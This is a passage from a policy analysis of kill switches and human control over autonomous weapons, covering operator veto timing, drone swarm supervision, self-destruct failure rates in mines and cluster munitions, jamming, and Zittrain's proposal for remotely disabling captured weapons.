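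The calculation leaves out mistaken stops. If a Patriot operator wrongly aborts an interceptor, a real missile may get through and kill people. Wrongly stopping a munition that targets trucks usually means losing one munition and missing one truck. This is a good reason to tell operators of attack drones to stop whenever they are in doubt, which would raise the share of wrong attacks they catch, but the same rule would be more dangerous in air defence.

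### One operator and many weapons

The problem gets worse when one person supervises many weapons. If 20 alarms come up in a minute and each takes 15 seconds to examine, the operator can examine only four, and the other 16 attacks go ahead unexamined. Examining all 20 would take five operators working without a pause. If each alarm leaves only 10 seconds, as in the drone example, the operator cannot finish a 15-second check in time to stop any of the attacks.

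The operator could instead stop the whole swarm with one command. This takes only one decision, and the operator has to spot only one serious error to justify it. But it also calls off the attacks that were going right, so a commander in the middle of a battle will be reluctant to use it. The temptation to let the swarm continue is greatest when it mostly hits its targets and makes only occasional mistakes.

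DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran field exercises that come fairly close to this situation. In its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, and their answer is "Yes!". A single commander wearing a virtual reality headset directed the swarm from a room with no view of it. On the main days the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real machines and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

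The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. On a scale of 0 to 100, a score of 60 or higher counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 percent, indicated overload, and the commanders still completed their missions.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from two commanders who had both helped build the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other team members acted as safety spotters and changed batteries. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from a computer model for the visual part of the workload. That part would be the most useful to measure in someone whose job is to spot mistakes on a display.

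The 3 percent of estimates that showed overload also came in clusters. On the day DARPA brought visitors, the team launched as many machines as it could, and 70 of the 432 estimates in the first 35 minutes, about 16 percent, showed overload. The longest unbroken period of overload came shortly after the visitors left and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many machines were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. At 20 alarms a minute, about 70 alarms would have arrived in that time. The commander rated the workload at 39 as the period began, while the sensors put it at about 61. Adams and colleagues think stress and fatigue raised some of the sensor readings, so the true workload may lie between the two figures. If the sensors were more accurate than the commander's rating, an overloaded supervisor may not realise it is time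 to ask for help.

The exercise did not test whether a commander would catch a wrong attack. The robots recognised hostile fighters and non-combatants by reading printed tags, similar to QR codes, and looking them up in a table. They had no blurred shapes or ambiguous people to misidentify, so the commander had no such errors to notice.

Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picks a "play", like a quarterback, instead of supervising each robot, because "a single human can't" drive that many vehicles individually. A typical play was to survey a building, and the software could choose which drones to send. The commander could end a play from a side panel, or order a single machine to halt or return. The study is therefore decent evidence that one trained person can direct about a hundred robots, and it makes it plausible that the same person could recall a group of them. It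 is not evidence that one person could review each strike by such a swarm and veto the bad ones.

### Setting limits beforehand instead

If people cannot reliably intervene in the last seconds, they could exercise more control before launch. The GGE debated this option in May 2025. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects anything.

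Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, replied that the paper seemed to treat kill switches as direct control and preset parameters as indirect control, without defining either term. The organisation accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary, but argued that how meaningful a kill switch is "depends on how much time the operator has to intervene". This is the timing condition, which the Patriot accidents and the swarm arithmetic both support. Mines Action Canada, another campaign group, objected that the paper seemed to assume a kill switch would cause no problems. It suggested returning to the GGE's earlier discussions of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. This bias is a serious concern when a supervisor has just read the machine's label on a target.

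Human Rights Watch also criticized preset limits, arguing that they lose value the further ahead someone sets them because the attacker has to judge proportionality at the time of a specific attack.

Governments disagreed about whether people must be in control while a weapon selects and engages targets. Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before then, and Australia said that the law does not necessarily require a person to be in control during those steps. France, in Varella's account, wanted commanders to limit each mission in time, space and objectives, and operators to be able to monitor whether the weapon stays reliable. It added that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon "if necessary and when it is feasible". Russia listed similar limits but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The ICRC also accepted that people need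 not have direct physical control at all times, as long as they keep control over the weapon's effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. Austria disagreed in part, saying that people need control in both the development and the engagement phases.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues for controlling weapons in advance, because training can speed up soldiers' practised reactions but not their careful deliberation. A human who has two seconds to approve or veto a strike is therefore not deliberating. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders and experts would decide beforehand which actions the weapon may take. They would rehearse in simulation, slowing down fast weapons and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision.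 After the weapon was used, investigators could compare what it did with what the directive allowed.

Devitt is right that a commander with hours to think will usually reason better than an operator with seconds. But the comparison with a patient's medical directive is weaker than it looks, because the patient accepts the consequences personally, while the commander decides for people near the target who never agreed to it. Devitt also leaves open whether the weapons will be predictable enough for such a directive to meet ethical and legal concerns.

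The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. They are divided over the timing problem Aurel Sari raised, which is that nobody can weigh the harm around a target before the weapon has found it. Shortening the search or shrinking its area can make it less likely that a family drives past during the attack, but if one does, detecting it takes something more than these limits, such as a person with a live view and enough time, who could sometimes do so.

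Limits still have one large advantage in that they work on every attack without anyone having to notice anything. If a weapon without limits would make 100 wrong attacks, a stop command that works 47 percent of the time, as in the invented example, would leave 53. Limits that removed 80 of the 100 would leave 20 with no operator watching, and adding the stop command would bring that down to about 11. The figure of 80 is also invented, and real limits may not do as well. A human veto is likely to be more useful when added to strict limits than when used instead of them, because the operator then faces fewer alarms and can spend longer on each.

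Ireland suggested that weapons operating where few civilians are present, such as on the open sea, might need less direct control. Human Rights Watch replied that supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them as safe to use against tanks in a desert, but that states which had them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Limits that a commander sets for each mission could weaken in the same way, because the next commander can set looser ones. Limits that the manufacturer builds in are harder to loosen, but they cannot adapt to the mission.

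The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" remains in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS despite objections from Israel, Russia and the United States. The draft says that states should ensure a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, paying particular attention to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. Because the control need only suit the context, Germany can read the phrase as allowing control that ends at launch, while Austria can read it as requiring control until the strike. The difference matters much more when a weapon searches farmland for six hours than when it searches empty sea for ten minutes.

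## Switches that work without a person: the record of mines and cluster munitions

An automatic switch depends on only the last of the five premises behind remote deactivation, that the device works when it should. Arms makers have built self-destruct devices into mines and cluster munitions for decades, and a treaty has required them in some mines since the 1990s. The record of these devices is the best available test of a legally required kill switch, and they have performed much worse than the makers' own trials predicted.

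### The limits in the 1996 protocol

The CCW's amended mines protocol, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down. With both devices, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

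If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct by day 30, and up to 10 may still work on day 120. The back-up therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines that the first device missed, which is 99 percent. In general:

share of mines that fail to self-destruct × share of those mines on which the back-up also fails ≤ 0.001

The more reliable the self-destruct device, the less reliable the back-up needs to be. If only 1 percent of mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up could miss one in ten of those and still leave only one mine in 1,000 live. But a back-up that works on 99 percent of all mines may do worse on those whose first device has failed, since whatever broke the first device, such as a hard landing, may have broken the second too. A battery is a sensible back-up because it tends to run down whatever has happened to the timer.

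The limits apply to how a mine is "designed and constructed", but the protocol prescribes no test, type of ground or sample size for proving that a mine meets them. They count only activated mines, so both percentages exclude a mine that lands without arming, even though it still contains its explosive. They also allow all 10,000 mines to remain lethal for the first 30 days. Human Rights Watch (2004) calculated that a US self-destructing mine can take up to nineteen weeks after arming to deactivate completely.

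The same limits cover hand-laid anti-personnel mines, unless the army marks and fences the minefield, has soldiers monitor it and clears the mines before leaving. In effect, the protocol lets armies use mines with a timer and a battery that runs down instead of guarding and fencing the minefield.

### US mines in the 1991 Gulf War

The US military claimed to do far better than the protocol requires. *Military Operations* (2002), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives Pentagon figures that 99.99 percent of its scatterable mines self-destruct and that the back-up is even more reliable. The Pentagon's mines office had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and reported that none was live afterwards. By 2004, the government was claiming that the self-destruct system had not failed once in over 67,000 mines. The 2004 claim is stronger, because mines that fail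 to self-destruct can still end up inactive when their batteries run out.

The sample was large enough. No failures in 67,000 trials gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 22,000 (3 divided by 67,000). About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support the protocol's limit of one in a thousand. It is less certain that conditions on the proving ground resembled those in a war.

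US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, nearly all of them Gator mines dropped from aircraft, with timers set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they should have left about 12 duds. An American contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977 duds there.

The Department of Defense (2002) objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The objection is strong, since the contractor had listed 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine and US forces had fired only 432. Either the contractor's identifications or the military's usage records must be wrong. The records were uncertain too, since the Army told GAO it was unsure whether it had laid two further minefields. The count for another artillery-fired type also looks odd, at 185 duds from 432 mines. But even without both types, 1,046 Gator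 duds remain, nearly 90 times the dozen expected from all the mines together. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the contractor's recording thorough and accurate, and the department offered GAO no figures of its own.

Those 1,046 duds were 0.9 percent of the Gator mines used. The true rate was probably higher, because many Gators fell outside that sector. For the anti-personnel Gators alone, the rate was 3 percent (841 of 27,535). The amended protocol did not yet exist, but 3 percent would have been well within its 10 percent limit. A state could leave hundreds of times more duds than its tests predicted and still meet that part of the standard.

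Nobody knows whether the mines would have met the second limit, which would have allowed about 27 of the anti-personnel Gators to function after 120 days. The contractor's staff treated the duds as hazardous and believed that some Gators had exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine that explodes from heat after its battery has died is arguably no longer functioning as a mine, but it can still kill someone nearby.

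Other Army figures were worse than those from the proving ground. According to a 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine at over 7 percent with short timers and over 10 percent with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but the testers classed only one as a hazardous dud. Before dealing with Gator duds, bomb disposal teams waited 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a safety margin of about half that time.

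Terrain explains some of the difference. Between 5 and 15 percent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. Some types arm only if they settle within 30 seconds, and reliability drops on sand, slopes, snow and vegetation. In Kuwait, wind buried some mines and uncovered others.

GAO also describes a reporting failure that no timer could have fixed. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, so ground units unknowingly drove through minefields. The services attributed no US casualties to US mines, but 46 casualties came from unidentified mines.

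### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that an artillery shell scatters over a target, 49 to a shell. Its fuze should fire on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning delay should set the bomblet off 15 seconds after arming. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions cited the M85 as proof that a self-destruct device could keep the failure rate below 1 percent. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 percent.

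*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared test results from a Norwegian range with what clearance teams found after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. King is a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and opposes cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while it was leading the drive for a ban.

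| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | 196 at most | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site at Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The Lebanese rates are roughly ten times the test rate, but they come from only eight shells. The team verified 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail and could calculate a rate at three. King and colleagues concede that the sample is skewed, because clearance teams knew of the sites only through the duds. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, about 61 percent of shells would leave no duds (0.99 to the power of 49), and those strikes would never enter the sample. This could inflate the average, but it cannot explain the whole gap. At 1 percent, the four shells at the first site would have left about two duds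 instead of 19.

The team also excluded shells that opened too low or failed to open. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds, which are just as dangerous to the landowner.

The trials barely tested the back-up self-destruct device, because nearly every bomblet explodes at once on the test range's hard gravel. The main fuze failed to work as designed in only 130 of the 9,408 bomblets. Of these, 95 had never armed, and the device's delay cannot set off a bomblet that has not fully armed. The delay worked in 26 of the other 35. It therefore caught one in five of all the failures and cut the dud rate from 1.38 to 1.11 percent. A back-up for mines that only just meet the protocol's 10 percent limit would have to catch 99 in 100.

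The design makes this worse because the delay and the main fuze share one detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. About half of the duds in Lebanon from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so neither the delay nor the main fuze had worked.

King and colleagues list many reasons why bomblets fail more often in combat than in tests, including soft ground, vegetation, age, poor storage and tired gun crews. Few of these applied in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard, the crews were professionals under little fire, and the bomblets were 16 years old and well kept. Faster-spinning shells also produce more duds, and guns with longer barrels can fire shells at higher speeds than in the Norwegian tests, but the study does not establish which charges the Israeli crews used. Much of the tenfold gap is unexplained, which is a reason to distrust test results even when battlefield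 conditions seem favourable.

Some manufacturers and governments preferred to count only "hazardous" duds, leaving out those that had not armed. Norwegian testers put unarmed duds into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and 19.4 percent of the M85s exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*. The M85's self-destruct device also makes clearance harder. A specialist can sometimes make an older bomblet safe by pushing part of its fuze back in, but the device prevents this.

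### What the cluster munitions treaty requires

In 2008, governments negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions had to decide whether a self-destruct device should exempt a weapon from the ban. They decided that it should not be enough by itself. The treaty text, which the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) reproduces, exempts such a munition only if it meets five conditions together:

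- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 fails all five criteria. The treaty sets no maximum failure rate, and there is a good case for leaving one out. King and colleagues had argued that nobody could check a failure rate reliably, since no affordable test covers the range of ground, weather and handling in a war. The limit on the number of submunitions is much easier to check, and it reduces the harm when the switch fails. At a 10 percent failure rate, a munition with nine submunitions leaves about one dud, while a shell of M85s leaves about five.

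The third condition describes submunitions that use their own sensors to search for a vehicle as they fall, which comes close to the GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon. The convention is therefore the closest existing law comes to requiring automatic switches on a weapon that finds its own target. It requires both devices, unlike the "and/or" clause in the GGE's draft.

Some governments still regard the devices as enough. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) reports that in January 2020 the Trump administration allowed US forces to use mines with self-destruct and self-deactivation features anywhere in the world. Lithuania, which has since left the cluster munitions treaty, cited improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms when it gave notice in 2024. In response, Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) maintains that no newer munition meaningfully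 alters the M85 findings. The organisation is defending its own study, but anyone who claims progress should produce counts from real strikes, not only from test ranges.

### An expiry date in Stuxnet

Software can use the same kind of timer. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Its developers programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. The preset date was useful because they could not count on sending a stop command to copies inside the plant, where the control computers had no internet connection.

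But the expiry date came too late to do much good. A security firm in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010, two years before it expired. By the end of September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most in Iran but many elsewhere. The damage at Natanz had already happened. The check also relied on each infected computer's own clock, which might be wrong.

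Stuxnet did little physical harm elsewhere, mainly because its sabotage code was written to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. This narrow target protected other factories from the first day, while the expiry date mostly limited how long leftover copies could circulate.

### How far the record applies to autonomous weapons

A timer works without a communications link or an operator. It is most valuable for weapons that come down without exploding, and the record of mines and bomblets applies almost directly to those. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of 10,000 drones crash with their warheads intact. A back-up that worked on 99 percent of them would leave 20 dangerous, while one that worked on a fifth, like the M85 bomblet's in the Norwegian tests, would leave 1,600.

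A serious test would therefore use drones that have crashed, got wet or lost power, because those are the ones that need the back-up. It would count every warhead that can still explode when someone handles it, whether or not the drone had armed it. The back-up should also share as few parts as possible with the main device.

Self-destruct timers work very well for mines, but they don't prevent harm during a drone's mission. The danger from a mine adds up for as long as it stays active, so a mine that would have lasted 30 years but stops after 30 days loses more than 99 percent of its dangerous life. A drone may find and attack something within minutes of launch, as the quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly did. Designers have to set its timer to outlast the mission, so every attack comes before the timer runs out. The timer protects a farmer who finds the drone a week later, but not a driver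 whose van the software mistakes for a military truck.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) attributes the ban on anti-personnel mines to the lack of human control over when they explode, and compares autonomous weapons to mines for that reason. A self-destruct timer shortens the time a mine is active, but nobody can control the mine during that time. The Ottawa Convention therefore bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they self-destruct.

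Timers can prevent attacks on the wrong target by weapons that search for hours. If a munition could search for six hours and was equally likely to attack the wrong target in each hour, a two-hour limit would prevent two thirds of its wrong attacks. It would also prevent about two thirds of its correct attacks, so a commander has a reason to set the timer as long as the rules allow. States negotiated a maximum of 30 days for scattered anti-personnel mines, although the US mines used in 1991 could be set for at most 15 days.

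## Enemy interference, capture and the question of who holds the switch

An enemy cannot jam a mine's timer, because the timer receives no signals. Remote deactivation depends on a signal, and the enemy will try to block it, fake it or capture the equipment that sends it. Whoever can send the stop command also has power over the army that uses the weapon, which matters a great deal when that army bought it from another country.

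### The lost-link dilemma

A lost-link rule has to account for an enemy who breaks the link on purpose. If the weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the operator's signal. If it carries on without contact, the operator cannot call it back.

Suppose jamming breaks the link between the operator and the weapon on 60 of every 100 flights. If the weapon stops when it loses the link, the army loses 60 attacks. If it carries on, the army keeps all 100, but on 60 of them nobody can send a stop command, which endangers people near a wrongly chosen target. Better jamming makes both problems worse. The designer can choose between them, but only a link that is harder to break reduces them.

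Commanders have a strong reason to let the weapon continue, because they notice every attack they lose but may never learn of a wrong one. In the earlier invented example, a stop command prevented about 47 percent of wrong attacks when 70 percent of commands arrived. If jamming cut arrivals to 20 percent and nothing else changed, the command would prevent about 14 percent. The figure would probably be even lower, because jamming often cuts off the drone's video too, and an operator without video is less likely to notice a problem.

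One rule between stopping and carrying on would let the weapon finish attacking a target that a person had already approved but not pick new ones. This is close to what the Pentagon's 2012 directive required of semi-autonomous weapons. It works well when people choose the targets, but a weapon that finds its own has no approved target to finish attacking, so the rule would make it stop.

The weapon could also keep searching for a couple of minutes in case the link returns. This deals with brief dropouts, but an enemy can jam for longer than that.

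The best compromise is probably to vary the rule by place. A munition that loses its control link might carry on over open sea but stop over a town. This requires a reliable position, and an enemy who jams the control link may jam satellite navigation as well. A weapon without a known position would have to stop as if it were over a town, so the enemy could stop it by jamming both.

The GGE's December 2025 clause on deactivation does not settle these questions. A state could argue that its weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner" because the stop command works when nobody is jamming it. A stricter clause would require states to specify what a weapon does when it loses its communications link and to test the stop command against jamming.

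### How jamming in Ukraine favours autonomy

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an operator is 5 kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger. An attacking drone also flies low, where hills and buildings block the operator's signal. The link is therefore usually weakest in the last few hundred metres, when an operator would need it to veto the attack.

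Both armies in Ukraine jam drones all along the front, and one response has been to let software steer the final approach. The 500-metre takeover described earlier suits these conditions because the pilot picks the target while the link still works and the software flies the stretch where the link tends to fail. But if the link does fail, the pilot cannot abort the attack, so jamming can disable the kill switch even when a person chose the target.

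The next step is to let the software find the target too. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts this among the military attractions of autonomy in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, since a weapon that needs no constant link can in theory operate where the signal is lost. Blanchard gives no figures on jamming. The unconfirmed account of the Bakhmut test is consistent with this point, because during the search the drones had no control link for the Russians to jam. Without that link, their operators also could not recall them.

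Jamming does not force an army to take that step. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers cannot disrupt the video and commands the fibre carries, so the pilot can see the target and call off the attack almost until impact. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. An army that accepts these drawbacks can keep its kill switch, at least on short flights with one pilot per drone. Fibre is much less practical for munitions that circle for hours or for large swarms, where being able to recall the weapon matters most.

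The drone maker Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine's government bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If he is right, the government has also resisted the incentive to use full autonomy, at least to some extent. Such a ban becomes harder to keep as jamming improves.

### Five ways to defeat a switch

A kill switch can fail because the enemy jams a genuine command, forges a false one, steals the authority to send commands, or captures the weapon and removes the switch. The weapon's own army can also remove the switch.

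| What goes wrong | Broad remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked command:** the real stop command never arrives | Links that resist jamming, a second type of link, and automatic expiry as a back-up | Money, weight and range; expiry also ends correct missions |
| **Forged command:** the weapon accepts a false one | Authentication, so that the weapon obeys only commands that prove the sender has a secret key | Units must distribute and replace keys, and a unit with the wrong key cannot stop its own weapon |
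| **Stolen authority:** an enemy or insider gets real keys or control of a command post | Several people must agree, and keys expire quickly | Slower stops, and more people to reach |
| **Removal after capture:** the captor takes out the switch | Tamper-resistant parts, and a switch built into components the weapon cannot work without | Harder repairs and accidental lock-outs; a skilled captor may only be delayed |
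| **Removal by the owner:** the army disables its own switch | Inspection and legal penalties | Intrusive checks; no device can reliably stop an owner who controls the design |

The remedies for blocked and forged stop commands conflict. Authentication makes a weapon ignore any command it cannot verify, including a genuine one that jamming has garbled. A weapon that obeyed every stop command would be easier for both its operator and the enemy to stop.

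Designers can limit the damage from a forged command or a stolen key by building the stop channel so that it can only stop the weapon. A thief with the key could then ground a fleet of drones, and its owner might lose a battle. If the same key could also assign new targets, the thief would control an armed fleet. A forged self-destruct command that reached drones on the back of a truck could kill the crew, so self-destruct should not work until the weapon is in flight.

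Requiring several people to agree to a stop helps protect against stolen keys. Suppose three officers each hold a key, an enemy has a 5 percent chance of stealing any one key, and each officer is reachable 90 percent of the time. If any single key can stop the weapons, the enemy has about a 14 percent chance of being able to stop them, and the army can do so 99.9 percent of the time. If a stop needs two of the three keys, the enemy's chance falls to about 0.7 percent and the army's to 97.2 percent.

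That looks like an excellent trade, but the figures are invented and apply only if thefts are independent, whereas one raid on a headquarters might capture all three keys. Two officers also take longer to agree than one takes to act. Requiring two keys therefore makes sense for recalling a whole fleet, but not for vetoing an attack that is ten seconds from impact.

Removal by the owner is the hardest of the five to prevent. An army whose drones keep stopping because of jamming or forged commands will want to disconnect the switch, and if the switch is software, an inspector may find no trace of the change. Kill switches guard against error and loss of control, but they do very little against deliberate crimes, because a commander who intends an unlawful attack will not use even an intact switch.

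### Zittrain's proposal after Mosul

The best-known proposal for switches that work after capture came from the war against Islamic State. In June 2014 the group took the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of US-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It used the captured weapons to help seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders. The United States responded with air strikes and by rearming the Kurds, which brought more weapons into the conflict.

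Jonathan Zittrain, then director of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, argued in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American) that manufacturers should consider building a way to disable medium and heavy weapons remotely, such as tanks, jets and anti-aircraft missiles. He thought the world already had too many small arms for a switch to make much difference. People operate all of these weapons, but a captured autonomous weapon raises the same problem, and its captor needs fewer trained crew to use it.

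Zittrain compared the idea to the feature that lets people disable a stolen iPhone, and noted that thefts had plummeted after Apple introduced it. The comparison is weak for tanks, because a tank is useful without a network, while most phone thieves want to sell the phone, which is worth little if it cannot connect. A phone also stays within reach of cell towers. When an interviewer raised this in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain replied that a switch would be a smaller change for military hardware that already depends on distant communications, such as remotely piloted drones, which is a good answer for drones but not for tanks.

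Zittrain suggested giving a weapon an expiry date, after which it would work only if it received a coded renewal, perhaps from a satellite. Renewals would go out routinely unless somebody reported the weapon stolen, so disabling it would not require a stop command. The codes could use digital signatures, in which the key that checks a code cannot produce a new one, so a captor who took the weapon apart would not learn how to make renewals.

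According to Zittrain, an adversary who hacked a system in which weapons expire unless renewed could at most keep a weapon running past its expiry date, and could not switch off one that was still valid. This is mostly right, but an enemy could also block renewals until the weapon expired, so the owner would need to choose the renewal period carefully. With a 30-day period, a captured weapon would keep working for 15 days on average, and an enemy would have to block renewals for up to 30 days to disable a weapon the owner still held. With a one-day period, a captor would get about 12 hours of use, but a single day without contact could leave a friendly unit with tanks that don't work.

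A 30-day renewal period might have made a difference in Iraq, where Islamic State took the Mosul Dam about eight weeks after it took Mosul. This assumes the group could not have bypassed the lock by then. Renewal codes would not stop a munition that picks the wrong target an hour after launch, because its code would still be valid.

Zittrain named three possible holders of the switch. The simplest was the army that received the weapons. The supplying government could also hold it, which Zittrain said would turn "weaponry into a service rather than a product" and might drive many buyers elsewhere. The most radical option was the UN Security Council. Zittrain accepted that states such as China and Russia would usually veto using the switch, but thought it might work against a group that every member opposed.

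Zittrain wanted buyers to know about the switch and agree to it. In an interview reported in *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015), he insisted that he was proposing an open mechanism and said he probably shouldn't have called it a kill switch. He cited landmines as a warning, since the army that lays them may not care whether they still work years after the war.

Zittrain also saw that switches could put more working weapons in the wrong hands. Governments might supply more weapons if they believed they could disable them later, and captors might then find the switches easy to circumvent. Suppose a switch disables 60 percent of captured weapons. If 100 weapons are captured, 40 still work. But if the switch persuades the supplier to send three times as many, and the enemy captures the same share, 300 are captured and 120 still work, more than the 100 there would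 have been without a switch. The benefit disappears once transfers reach two and a half times their original level. Nobody knows how much a switch would increase transfers, but the less effective the switch, the smaller the increase needed to cancel its benefit. If it disables only 20 percent of captured weapons, an increase of a quarter is enough.

The critics' replies were mostly scathing. Many were reader comments on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, that linked to the essay without giving a view. Because most of the commenters used pseudonyms, their comments can be judged only on their arguments, several of which are good.

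Zittrain mentioned an analyst's idea of using GPS to confine anti-aircraft missiles given to Syrian rebels to Syria. One reader pointed out that cheap devices can jam GPS. If the missile won't fire without a GPS signal, the Syrian government can disable it with a jammer. If it fires anyway, a terrorist can take it to Newark, jam GPS there and fire it. This is the lost-link dilemma applied to location. The same reader objected that missiles sit switched off in bunkers for up to twenty years, so they may have no running clock to make them expire.

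Other readers thought a switch would surprise an enemy only once, because everyone would then learn to remove it. They also thought friendly troops would remove it once an enemy had triggered it. Another noted that armies already have a policy of destroying equipment when capture is imminent, but that doesn't answer Zittrain, who was writing about an army that had fled without doing so.

Zittrain conceded to Popular Science that physical possession of a device is often "game over" for its security. He asked instead how much time and effort it takes to break the lock, which seems the right standard. If a specialist had needed two weeks to unlock each tank, Islamic State would have had far fewer of them in the first months. The delay would matter less for cheap drones, because a captor could discard the locked electronics and reuse the motors and airframe. One reader mentioned a more thorough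 solution, a programme DARPA announced in January 2013 to develop electronics that dissolve into their surroundings when triggered. That could leave a captor with no electronics to modify, but an enemy who triggered it early would destroy the weapon's electronics.

### Codes and destruct commands for nuclear weapons

Zittrain cited the permissive action link, a lock on American nuclear weapons that prevents anyone from activating them without the correct codes. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept many nuclear weapons on allied territory.

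Such a lock keeps the weapon unusable until somebody sends a code, whereas a kill switch leaves it usable until somebody sends a command. If communications fail, a locked weapon stays safe. Codes are therefore a good protection against theft and unauthorised use, and an army could adopt them for autonomous weapons by requiring a fresh code before each activation. But the lock has no further effect once someone enters the code, so it cannot help with a weapon that has already launched and is heading for the wrong target.

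It would also be hard to make these locks work as well on other weapons. Nuclear weapons are few, expensive and heavily guarded, and detonating one requires such precise timing that designers can make the lock very hard to bypass. Ordinary warheads are much simpler, and an army may have hundreds of thousands of them. Even for nuclear weapons, governments have disagreed about whether the protection is worth the risk that a genuine order will fail. Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from shore, because the attack they would be responding to might have killed the people who hold the codes.

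A closer precedent is the proposal to destroy nuclear missiles after an unauthorised or accidental launch. Test missiles carry devices that let safety officers destroy them if they go off course. In 1990 the American physicist Sherman Frankel argued for putting a similar device, with secure codes, on operational missiles, where it might save a city in the worst case.

The main objection is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy a genuine retaliatory strike in flight, and even the suspicion of this could weaken deterrence. Giving each missile its own code would limit the damage from a single stolen code, but the United States has not put a device for destroying them in flight on its operational missiles. Few errors could be worse than a mistaken nuclear launch, so its caution is a discouraging sign for how readily states will accept remote stop commands on other weapons. However,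 a stolen code would do far less harm with ordinary munitions. Losing a few hundred drones to false stop commands would be a serious problem for an army, but losing its retaliatory force could leave a nuclear state unable to deter an attack.

### Switches in a supplier's hands

Buyers of American weapons have worried for years that the supplier might hold a hidden switch. A reader who replied to Zittrain gave the F-35 fighter as an example of a weapon that depends too much on its software for a captor to bypass a switch. The same reader asked which country would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm. European politicians raised the question publicly in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts that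 statement.

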